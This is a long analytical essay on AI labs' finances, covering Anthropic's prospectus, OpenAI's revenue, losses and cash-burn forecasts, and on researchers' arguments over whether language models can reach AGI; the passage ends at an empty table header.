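Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep a share. Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue and records the cloud company's share as a sales expense. OpenAI has reportedly counted only its own share when Microsoft sells OpenAI models to cloud customers, but it counts ChatGPT subscriptions in full.

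Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20, and running the model costs the lab $60. The lab reports $100 of revenue and a 20% margin under gross counting, or $80 and a 25% margin under net counting. It makes $20 either way, so the choice of method can make one lab look larger than another but can't turn a loss into a profit.

Anthropic's accounts show the most that gross counting could have added to its revenue. Franzen reports that the company spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of the year, excluding personnel. Even if all of that went to the cloud companies, net revenue would have been about $13.1 billion instead of $16.3 billion. The same deduction from the third quarter would leave Anthropic with about $55 billion of annualized revenue, still slightly more than OpenAI's $50 billion at the end of November. Gross counting doesn't explain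 Anthropic's growth, because the marketplaces' share of revenue has barely changed since 2025.

### The third-quarter slowdown

Anthropic's growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Percentage growth usually falls as a company gets bigger, but the increase in dollars fell too, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

According to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, growth would have been about 52%, so they explain only a small part of the slowdown. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts more weight on the products, writing that people disliked several of Anthropic's new models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. He thinks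 growth probably picked up again in the fourth quarter. Growth had also slowed to 48% at the end of 2025 and then nearly tripled.

If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic lost customers to a competitor, and overall demand for AI was stronger than you would infer from Anthropic's figures. That would be good news for the industry but less so for any one lab, because customers who switch this easily limit what each lab can charge.

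Falling prices could become a larger problem. Anthropic stated in its prospectus that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). A customer would have to run about 67% more tasks on the new model for Anthropic to earn the same amount. Some current revenue may also disappear. Fried reports that 5–7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months came from customers who broke its rules, and some outside experts believe many of them were using Claude's answers to train competing models.

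IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors about its growth: "We cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all."

### Sales, commitments and the stock market listing

Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing, because its roughly $900 billion of commitments are far larger than its sales. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, the company would take in about $68 billion over the following year. It has $70.7 billion of commitments due in the same period, so it would have nothing left for salaries.

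However, Anthropic could come close to breaking even without explosive growth. If it kept adding $5.4 billion of revenue each quarter, it would take in about $122 billion over that year. The commitments would use 58% of this, and other costs would use about 44% if they stayed at their second-quarter share of revenue. This is a rough calculation, and costs may be higher, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150–175 billion of estimated compute payments outside the total, spread over several years.

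Anthropic's customers can afford to spend more. Half of the Fortune 500 pay it at least $100,000 a year, but in the third quarter their spending on Anthropic was less than 0.1% of their total expenses. The technology analyst Ben Bajarin, quoted by Fried, estimates that businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on software. Anthropic's sales are currently running at less than 5% of that. Customers may not choose to spend more, but sales could grow several times over without AI replacing whole professions.

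Anthropic also has time to find out. On 18 November 2026 it priced its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70–78, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the sale was to raise about $79 billion, and that seven partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock. Together with the $146.6 billion of cash, investments and available credit that Anthropic had at the end of September, this comes to about $252 billion, which would cover more than half of the commitments due before the end of 2030 without counting any revenue.

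The valuation is weaker evidence than the accounts. At $1.5 trillion, investors paid about 22 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, and some of them were surely betting on much more than coding tools. Anthropic encouraged that bet by telling investors that it is working toward a "country of geniuses in a data center", and Mowshowitz thinks its core business plan is to automate AI research. So the best evidence that ordinary products can pay comes from a company that intends to build much more than that, and some of its commitments may make sense only if it succeeds in doing so.

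The case is harder to make for OpenAI than for Anthropic, whose operations brought in cash in the first half of 2026. In July, OpenAI expected to burn $278 billion by the end of 2030. It also has far more free users. To pay its suppliers with revenue from ordinary products, OpenAI would have to win many more business customers, some of them from Anthropic, or earn much more from ChatGPT's free users.

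## The case that language models will not lead to AGI

Several leading researchers doubt that coding assistants will become generally intelligent, though the assistants could pay for OpenAI's data centers without doing so. Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and Richard Sutton think language models are the wrong foundation for AGI. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years and now chairs AMI Labs, a start-up taking a different approach to AI, and Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Ilya Sutskever, Andrej Karpathy and Demis Hassabis think language models are part of the way to AGI but that getting there will also take new ideas. Sutskever and Karpathy helped found OpenAI, and Hassabis runs Google DeepMind.

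The difference matters to investors because, if LeCun is right, OpenAI's lead in language models is worth little in the race to AGI. The chips would keep some value on either view, since data centers can also train other kinds of neural network. Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview that labs whose progress stalled could still earn "stupendous revenue", though perhaps not profits, because they would be selling similar products.

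The doubters rely on four main arguments, each with two premises.

| Missing ability | First premise | Second premise |
|---|---|---|
| A model of the physical world | General intelligence requires predicting what actions will do | Predicting tokens does not teach this reliably |
| Learning from consequences | Intelligence means learning to reach goals from the results of one's own actions | Language models learn to imitate people |
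| Solving unfamiliar problems | A general intelligence can handle problems unlike those it practiced | Language models do this unreliably |
| Continual learning | Most jobs require people to keep what they learn at work | A model's parameters stop changing when its developer releases it |

Each pair implies that language models will not become AGI unless somebody adds the missing ability. LeCun thinks this will take a different kind of system, while Hassabis thinks it may take one or two more breakthroughs.

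### The physical world

LeCun often compares a model's training data with what a small child sees. The Chinese technology site IT之家 set out his arithmetic on 30 November 2026:

- Text: 20–30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 60–90 terabytes
- Vision: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes per second ≈ 115 terabytes

LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 100 terabytes of data through the eyes, roughly as much as the largest models take in from nearly all the public text on the internet. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

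Counting bytes is a crude way to measure what someone can learn, because one second of vision is nearly identical to the next, while a page of text may condense years of work. Children born blind still grow up intelligent. The labs also no longer train on text alone. LeCun acknowledged in Seoul in October that today's models capture knowledge from images and video as well (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*).

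His other argument is about the method of prediction, so it applies to those models too. IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports his view that predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but most of the real world is much harder to predict. A program that tries to predict every pixel in a video of a tree has to guess how each leaf will move, a detail almost nobody needs.

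AMI Labs is working on a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which avoids predicting the pixels. One network, the encoder, turns the present scene x into a list of numbers, E(x), and does the same for the later scene y. A second network, the predictor P, estimates the later list from the earlier one and an action a. Training reduces the distance between the estimate and the actual result:

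error = distance between P(E(x), a) and E(y)

The encoder can omit a tree's leaves and keep the position of its trunk. The system plans by trying sequences of actions in the predictor and choosing one that should end in the desired state. Training needs a safeguard to stop the encoder from giving every scene the same list of numbers, which would eliminate the prediction error but carry no information about the scenes.

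In a study published on 29 October, LeCun and Randall Balestriero say that a small model with good training data represents the world better than a language model 660 times larger (Cadot, 2026, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*). This is evidence that making a model larger is an inefficient way to give it this ability, but it doesn't show that a language model can't acquire it, or that the small model could do a language model's other tasks.

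This autumn's results in mathematics have not changed LeCun's mind. In Seoul he said that AI proves theorems while robots struggle with chores a ten-year-old can do without training. The Korean news site iNews24 quotes him as saying that, outside mathematics and software, current AI only replays accumulated human knowledge. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. LeCun joked that an AI that still couldn't drive was "une drôle de superintelligence" (a funny sort of superintelligence) (Imperatrice, 2026, *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*).

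LeCun's exception for software covers the labs' best market. His driving example needs a qualification, since Waymo's cars already carry passengers without a driver in several American cities, though only in areas the company has prepared for. No car can yet drive anywhere a person can. His stronger point is that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. Whether any of this rules out AGI depends on the definition. The tests by Morris and Hendrycks cover only mental tasks, so a system could pass them without being able to load a dishwasher.

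LeCun does not accept AGI as a goal. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that human intelligence is not general either. Even Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, plays poorly compared with an ordinary chess program. The paper proposes measuring how quickly a system learns new and important tasks. Hassabis had objected that denying that people are general confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory. Their argument weakens the common criticism that language models are good at some tasks and bad at others, because it implies that the same is true of people.

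### Learning from consequences

Sutton defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals by adapting behavior. In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he said that models trained mainly on human data have no goal and receive no reward, so they can't tell whether their actions were good or check whether their statements were true (金's report for Yicai). He added that developers have used up much of the best human data, and that copying people can't generate new knowledge. He wants agents to learn from the results of their actions, because the supply of such data grows as the agents become more capable.

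That describes pre-training well, but not the reinforcement learning that now follows it. A model that gets a reward when a computer accepts its proof is learning from consequences. Google DeepMind's mathematics system AlphaProof, which Sutton uses as an example of learning from experience, started from a pre-trained language model. So his second premise is out of date for tasks that a computer can score.

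Karpathy thinks this kind of training is still very inefficient. In an interview with Patel in October 2025, he compared it to "sucking supervision through a straw". The model may work for many minutes and receive a single score at the end, and training then reinforces every step of a successful attempt, including the mistaken ones. A person would look back and work out which steps had helped. Outside mathematics and programming, the score may also arrive months later or depend on somebody's opinion. Some decisions, such as hiring a particular person, can't be repeated a thousand times to see which choices turn out best.

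Sutton's alternative is an architecture called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a learned way of achieving a result, such as getting to the airport. The agent chooses its own subproblems, learns an option for each, and learns to predict where each option leads. It can then plan a journey in a few large steps instead of footstep by footstep. 胡 (2026), in a report for The Paper, writes that Sutton dismisses world models that work as low-level physics simulators. Sutton thinks a model should be able to answer questions such as whether taking a job would make someone happy. LeCun also wants abstract predictions, but Sutton objects to building in any human assumptions about space or physics.

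Sutton admits that nobody can yet build OaK in full. He says AGI could take 5, 10 or even 20 years. He gives a 10% chance that people will understand intelligence deeply by 2030, and a 50% chance by 2040 (金, 2026, *经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？*). In July he left John Carmack's company Keen to found Oak Lab (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Neither he nor LeCun has a finished replacement for language models, so an investor who agrees with them that language models won't lead to AGI should expect a longer wait for it.

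### Unfamiliar problems

Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks do well on problems close to their training examples and fail unpredictably further away. He wants to combine them with symbolic software, which follows explicit rules. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), he called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied it was a sign of AGI. Alpöge had guided Claude for months. They also relied on Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof, and on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. Biology and business have nothing comparable. The proof reminded Marcus of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 and led to little else.

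He also cited the proof's length, 250,000 pages, as a sign of inelegance. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later said this number was a joke and the real length was about 60,000 pages. Even 60,000 pages is far too long for anyone to read comfortably.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned for decades about advanced AI, draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. In a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that the methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including the work of improving AI. Marcus and Yudkowsky largely agree on why mathematics came first but disagree about how much other work anyone can test that well. The Deep Blue comparison seems weak because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude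 also writes software and answers legal questions. Marcus's point about Lean seems stronger, since a language model with a proof checker is close to the hybrid he has long recommended. But his hybrid would count as a language model under the broad definition used here.

Sutskever makes a milder version of the argument. He told Patel that models generalize dramatically worse than people, and compared them to a student who spends 10,000 hours on competitive programming and memorizes every technique. He contrasted this student with one who practices for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and probably has the better career. Sutskever said afterwards that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. Steady gains on tests are therefore consistent with his view.

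Hassabis has proposed a harder test: training a model only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. The Riemann proof would not pass this test, because Bernhard Riemann had stated the hypothesis in 1859 and Alpöge and Claude knew what they had to prove. Einstein also had to find the right question.

The best evidence against the whole argument is GPT-6 Astra's success with the new games of ARC-AGI-3, which shows that language models can handle some unfamiliar problems. Marcus and Sutskever can still argue that models need too much practice or fail in situations messier than a game.

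### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

The best-known experiment on this question is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), by researchers at Apple. They used puzzles because they could increase the difficulty in small steps and check every move with a simulator. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves N disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves and 10 disks need 1,023. The other puzzles involved swapping checkers, crossing a river and stacking blocks.

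Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode. The ordinary models did as well or better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero. As the puzzles neared that level of difficulty, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

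Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), listing Claude as his co-author. He later said he wrote it partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but two of its objections deserve an answer. One is that the models ran out of room to write down all the moves. When Lawsen asked them for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, they wrote it correctly. The other is that Apple marked the models wrong for failing some river puzzles that have no solution, since six or more pairs of travelers cannot all cross within the rules in a boat that holds three.

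The objection about the river is correct, but the one about space explains only part of the result. At roughly ten tokens per move, solving 10 disks takes about 10,000 tokens, far below the 64,000 that Apple allowed Claude. The limit would not matter until about 13 disks, and the models failed well before that. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments. Models solved river puzzles with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed, but they still failed on the Tower of Hanoi at around 8 disks, even when they could work on a few moves at a time.

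A sudden collapse on the whole puzzle can come from a small, steady rate of error. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the attempt, then:

chance of solving the puzzle = p^(2^N − 1)

With p = 99.9%, the chance is 88% for 7 disks, 36% for 10 and 0.03% for 13. LeCun has used the same formula for years to argue that long answers from language models must go wrong. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects one. In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues described a system that could catch mistakes in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They had a model choose one move at a time, sampled several answers for each move, and accepted an answer only once it led the others by a set number of votes. The system solved 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error.

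The remaining evidence supports a narrower claim than the title of Apple's paper. The reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure by themselves, even one they could describe or turn into a program. Simple software around the model was enough to overcome this failure on the Tower of Hanoi, though the drop in the models' reasoning effort is still a strange result. The paper also had no human comparison, and few people could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake.

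### Continual learning

An employee usually becomes far more useful over the first six months in a job, but a language model begins its thousandth task for a company with the same parameters as its first. In a June 2025 essay, Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away at the first mistake, and giving written advice to the next student. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the advice became. Sutton finds the phrase "continual learning" odd because "all learning is continual" (Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*).

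Developers can't simply keep training a model while people use it. The same parameters store many skills, so changes that help a model with one customer's files can damage its performance on everything else. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Networks can also lose the ability to learn. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of image tasks. Accuracy fell from about 89% on early tasks to about 77% on the 2,000th, roughly the accuracy of a much simpler linear model. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, repeatedly resets a few of the least useful units so they can learn something new.

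Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the ideas behind this algorithm make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The image experiments don't establish that, because they measured how well networks learned new tasks rather than how well they remembered old ones. The networks were also tiny compared with Claude or GPT-6. If he is right, though, a frontier lab could use the same ideas, and his objection would become a reason to expect better language models.

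Karpathy told Patel in 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, partly because one can't tell a model something and expect it to remember. He thinks the problems are difficult but solvable. His view of agents has since shifted, and in February 2026 he wrote that coding agents, which basically hadn't worked before December, now basically did. Hassabis also thinks continual learning is missing, as are long-term planning and consistency. But in December 2025 he said that scaled-up versions of current systems would be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it. Even Altman listed real-time learning as one of GPT-5.6's gaps.

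The usual reply is that a model can keep its memories outside its parameters, in notes and files that it searches and rereads before each task. The ARC Prize results support this, since Astra scored much higher when software preserved its earlier reasoning. But a game is much shorter than a career. A million tokens of context hold about 750,000 words, and a worker who reads and hears 20,000 words a day would fill that in less than two months. After that, the software has to summarize or discard some of the text, and it may lose a detail that matters the next year. Some skills are also hard to write down, such as playing the saxophone in Patel's example.

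Labs can also train a new model every few months on what earlier ones did at work. Every copy would then benefit from what any copy had learned, which no human workforce can manage. But customers would have to share their records, and the training would not help a model use what it had learned at one company a few days earlier. For many jobs, good notes and frequent new models may be enough. The second premise is true of today's products, but it is unclear how much of the world's paid work needs the kind of learning they lack.

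### A proof that learning is intractable

The arguments so far concern particular weaknesses. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes a much more general claim, that no practical method can learn human-like cognition from data. The paper imagines an engineer who has unlimited access to perfect examples of situations and suitable human behavior. She has to find a program, below a certain length, that picks suitable behavior at least slightly more often than chance. The proof is by contradiction:

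1. Computer scientists know of a very hard problem. Given a source of examples, one must decide whether some short program reproduces them perfectly or no short program predicts them better than chance.
2. Suppose the engineer had a fast method for her own task.
3. She could apply it to those examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, some short program fits; if not, none does.
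4. Her method would therefore solve the hard problem quickly, which nearly all experts believe is impossible. So she can't have a fast method.

"Fast" here means that the time needed does not explode as situations become more complex. If the theorem applied to real AI development, no budget would be large enough. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the near future are at best "decoys".

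In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Guerzhoy (2024) argues that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the examples. Step 3 works only if the engineer's method can handle any source of examples, including one designed to hide its pattern. But a method for learning human behavior only has to work on human behavior, which may be much more regular. Similarly, finding the best delivery route is very hard in the worst case, but software routinely finds excellent routes on ordinary maps.

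To repair the proof, van Rooij and colleagues would have to define "human-like" precisely and show that human behavior is among the hard cases. They would also have to consider the biases of particular networks, which find some patterns much more easily than others. Until someone does this, the theorem rules out only a learner that works on everything, which leaves open whether OpenAI can build AGI.

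### What AI researchers thought in 2025

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey with 475 respondents. Of these, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. About two-thirds of the respondents worked in universities and about a fifth in corporate research, and just over half were in North America.

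The respondents chose to take part, so their answers may differ from those of AI researchers in general by more than the four or so percentage points expected from a random sample. Academics may also see less of the labs' unreleased work and have less reason to praise it. The wording makes the result hard to interpret too. Hassabis, who suspects that AGI needs another breakthrough, and LeCun, who thinks the whole approach is wrong, could both have answered "unlikely". "Current approaches" also has no fixed meaning. Reasoning models were only months old, and respondents may have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning, tools and external memory counted as scaling or as new ideas.

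The Forecasting Research Institute has since started a recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which experts forecast AI's progress and effects. That is a different question, so the results can't show whether the 76% has changed. Expert expectations have also been unreliable lately. Yudkowsky noted that a week before Alpöge announced his proof, forecasters expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035.

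## How much revenue the spending requires

If language models do not lead to AGI, OpenAI will have to pay its suppliers from what it earns on chatbots, coding assistants and advertising. So far those products have cost far more than they have brought in. Most of OpenAI's figures come from leaked documents or people who have seen what it tells investors, so they are less reliable than those in Anthropic's prospectus.

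### Results for 2025 and 2026

OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent about $34 billion. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) breaks down these figures using documents that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
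| Cost of revenue (largely running the models) | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion |
| Other costs (the remainder) | $0.91 billion | $1.58 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion |

After the cost of revenue, OpenAI had $5.57 billion left in 2025, a gross margin of 43%. Research and development cost more than three times that, and over half of that spending went to Microsoft. Revenue still exceeded OpenAI's $10 billion target, according to Financial Times figures that Stan (2026) relays in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

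The 2026 figures come from reports on what OpenAI told its investors. The first-half figures are mainly from CBINEWS's *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧* (2026), and the third-quarter figures are mainly from Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted operating loss | Operating loss including stock pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | Not reported | $9.3 billion |
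| Second | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion | $12.3 billion |
| Third | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion | $13.5 billion |

OpenAI's adjusted loss fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue between the second and third quarters. But the total loss grew by $0.8 billion while revenue grew by $3.3 billion, so costs must have grown by $4.1 billion, or about $1.24 for each extra dollar of revenue. Some of that increase was surely spending on research that will bring in revenue later, if at all.

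The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the jump in sales to new models, aggressive price cuts and agents. But *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that annualized revenue at the end of November was still about $50 billion, the same as in September and roughly 20% below what OpenAI had expected. That implies an internal target of a little over $60 billion.

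The Wall Street Journal's sources partly blamed GPT-6.2, which several early testers disliked. One tester said he "genuinely hated" parts of it and would not choose it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. But the model came out in November, so it can't explain October. Price cuts may explain more. *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026) reports that in late July, OpenAI cut the price of one version of GPT-5.6 by 20% and another by 80%.

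### The $70 billion that became $50 billion

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 29 September that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, the Financial Times put it at almost $50 billion. Mills (2026) explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the higher figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales using Anthropic's gross method, which includes the cloud companies' share.

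Accounts differ on who restated the figure. Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated the $70 billion figure to investors, while a source told CNN that it did not come from OpenAI. *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) cites a third version, in which one investor calculated the figure after Friar said that annualized revenue had grown 70% since the end of June. The arithmetic is consistent with this version, since 70% growth gives $70 billion from a base of about $41 billion and $50 billion from a base of about $29 billion. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, or about $27 billion a year, which is much closer to the lower base.

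The accounting method probably can't explain the whole $20 billion gap if OpenAI's partners take the same cut as Anthropic's. Anthropic's partners take about 16% of sales, according to a Reuters analysis in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. Even if every OpenAI sale went through a partner, customers would be paying $50 billion ÷ 0.84, or about $60 billion. To reach $70 billion, the investor must have included sales from which OpenAI keeps a much smaller share than Anthropic does, or started from the wrong figure.

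A second $70 billion figure caused more confusion. In October, OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue would reach at least $70 billion by the end of 2026. After two flat months, annualized revenue would have to grow 40% in December to reach that target.

Annualized revenue is an imprecise measure. Landymore writes that OpenAI takes the money from active subscriptions in a given period and adds a projection of a year's usage based on recent data. A busy month can therefore raise the annualized figure by twelve times that month's increase. Quarterly revenue is more reliable, and by that measure 2026 is roughly on plan. OpenAI brought in $22.4 billion in the first three quarters, and a fourth quarter at the present pace would add $12.5 billion, bringing the year's total to about $35 billion.

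### Why the reported losses differ

News reports give OpenAI's third-quarter loss as either $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion. The smaller, adjusted figure leaves out $2.6 billion of shares given to employees, as 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) explains. The larger figure is the better measure because the shares are part of employees' pay.

For 2025 the gap is much wider:

| Measure of the 2025 loss | Amount | Why it differs |
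|---|---|---|
| Net loss | Nearly $39 billion | Includes a one-time accounting charge from OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure |
| Operating loss | $20.9 billion | Covers the business itself, including costs that took no cash |
| Cash burn | $8 billion | Counts only money that left the company, net of money that came in |

If the operating loss was $20.9 billion, TechSpot is wrong to suggest that a loss of about $8 billion, without the accounting charge, better reflects the underlying business. The $8 billion matches the cash burn in 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*. Cash burn can be lower than the operating loss when a company pays staff in shares, collects subscriptions in advance or settles its bills late. It can be higher when, for example, OpenAI pays a deposit for computing capacity that it will use and record as an expense in a later year.

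Both effects have appeared in 2026. In the first quarter, OpenAI burned $3.7 billion of cash against an operating loss of $9.3 billion. It now expects to burn $45 billion for the full year, so the other three quarters must average almost $14 billion each, slightly more than the third quarter's operating loss. 杨 attributes the rise mainly to computing contracts and hardware, including the Jalapeño chip and a consumer device. Because suppliers are paid in cash, cash burn is the more relevant figure for judging whether OpenAI can pay them.

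### OpenAI's forecast to 2030

The $45 billion that OpenAI now expects to burn in 2026 is 80% more than the $25 billion it expected in February. Revenue was about 16%, or roughly $5 billion, above the earlier forecast. If both comparisons start from the same plan, OpenAI spent about $25 billion more than it intended, with $5 billion coming from extra revenue and $20 billion from investors. The new forecast for 2027 is $105 billion of revenue and $40 billion of burn, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*.

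The only longer-term forecast is in the July presentation, which projected revenue of about $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030. Revenue would have to grow about 77% a year for four years to get there (36 × 1.77⁴ ≈ 350). The first column of the table fills in the missing years by assuming that growth rate throughout. The second uses the newer forecasts for 2026 and 2027, then assumes growth of 49% a year to reach the same $350 billion in 2030.

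| Year | Steady growth from July's figures | With December's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $36 billion | $35 billion |
| 2027 | $64 billion (interpolated) | $105 billion |
| 2028 | $112 billion (interpolated) | $157 billion (interpolated) |
| 2029 | $198 billion (interpolated) | $234 billion (interpolated) |
| 2030 | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| **Total** | **About $760 billion** | **About $881 billion** |

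The author, not OpenAI, calculated the interpolated amounts. On the steady path, five years of revenue would fall about $96 billion short of the $856 billion that OpenAI projected for compute and infrastructure. The projected cash burn of $278 billion would cover that shortfall and leave about $182 billion for staff, marketing and everything else, or 24% of revenue, which seems plausible. This calculation assumes that OpenAI pays the whole $856 billion in cash by 2030. Stan notes that partners finance much of the construction, so OpenAI may have allowed for higher costs elsewhere.

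On the December path, revenue would slightly exceed the compute bill. But the revenue needed in 2027 has become much harder to reach. Revenue grew about 2.7 times in 2026 and would have to triple in 2027, from a larger base. If annualized revenue starts the year at $50 billion and grows by the same percentage every month, it would have to grow about 12% a month, to nearly $190 billion by the end of the year, for OpenAI to collect $105 billion over the year. If it had started the year at $70 billion, as OpenAI told investors it would, 6.5% a month would have been enough.

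OpenAI's supporters can point out that it beat its revenue forecasts in both 2025 and 2026. Its projection for total burn had also improved, from $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July. The burn is very sensitive to growth, however:

| Growth per year after 2026 | Revenue in 2030 | Total revenue, 2026–2030 | Cash burn if spending stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | $350 billion | $760 billion | $278 billion |
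| 60% | $236 billion | $569 billion | $469 billion |
| 50% | $182 billion | $475 billion | $563 billion |
| 40% | $138 billion | $394 billion | $644 billion |

Growing 50% a year for four years would be a great success by ordinary standards, but at that rate OpenAI would need twice as much outside money. The last column is too pessimistic in one respect, because OpenAI would need fewer chips if it had fewer customers. How much it could save depends on the cancellation terms of its contracts, most of which are undisclosed.

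If OpenAI meets its July plan, it looks able to raise the money it needs. It would burn about $233 billion between 2027 and 2030. A source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which leaves roughly $100 billion to raise, or more if some of the $130 billion isn't cash. Anthropic raised about $100 billion in its listing. 张 reports that OpenAI expects to break even in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest, so investors would have to keep funding it for at least another two years before it made a profit.

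### What coding would have to earn

Coding is the product with the best sales record, so it is natural to ask whether it could bring in $350 billion a year by itself. Counts of programmers vary. The research firm SlashData put the number of professional developers at about 36.5 million in early 2025, and Evans Data, another research firm, had forecast 28.7 million developers for 2024. With 30 million, the sum is:

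$350 billion ÷ 30 million developers ≈ $11,700 per developer per year

OpenAI would need $975 a month from every professional developer in the world, about two-thirds of what the heaviest users of Claude Code on Anthropic's plan for large organizations spend. That is about 9% of the median pay of American software developers, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics put at about $133,000 in May 2024. Most developers live outside the United States and earn less. For a developer who earns $30,000, it would be 39% of their pay.

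They would also have to spend it all with OpenAI. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue was only 37% of its combined revenue with Anthropic, and Anthropic is the stronger of the two in coding. The gross margin matters as well, because OpenAI pays for research out of what is left after running the models. At a 50% margin, $350 billion of sales leaves $175 billion. At the 39% margin that 张 reports for the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI would need about $449 billion of sales to have the same amount left. In general:

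spending per developer = money needed after running costs ÷ (gross margin × OpenAI's share × number of developers)

The table keeps the money needed at $175 billion.

| Developers | OpenAI's share of their spending | Gross margin | Spending per developer per year | Share of median US pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
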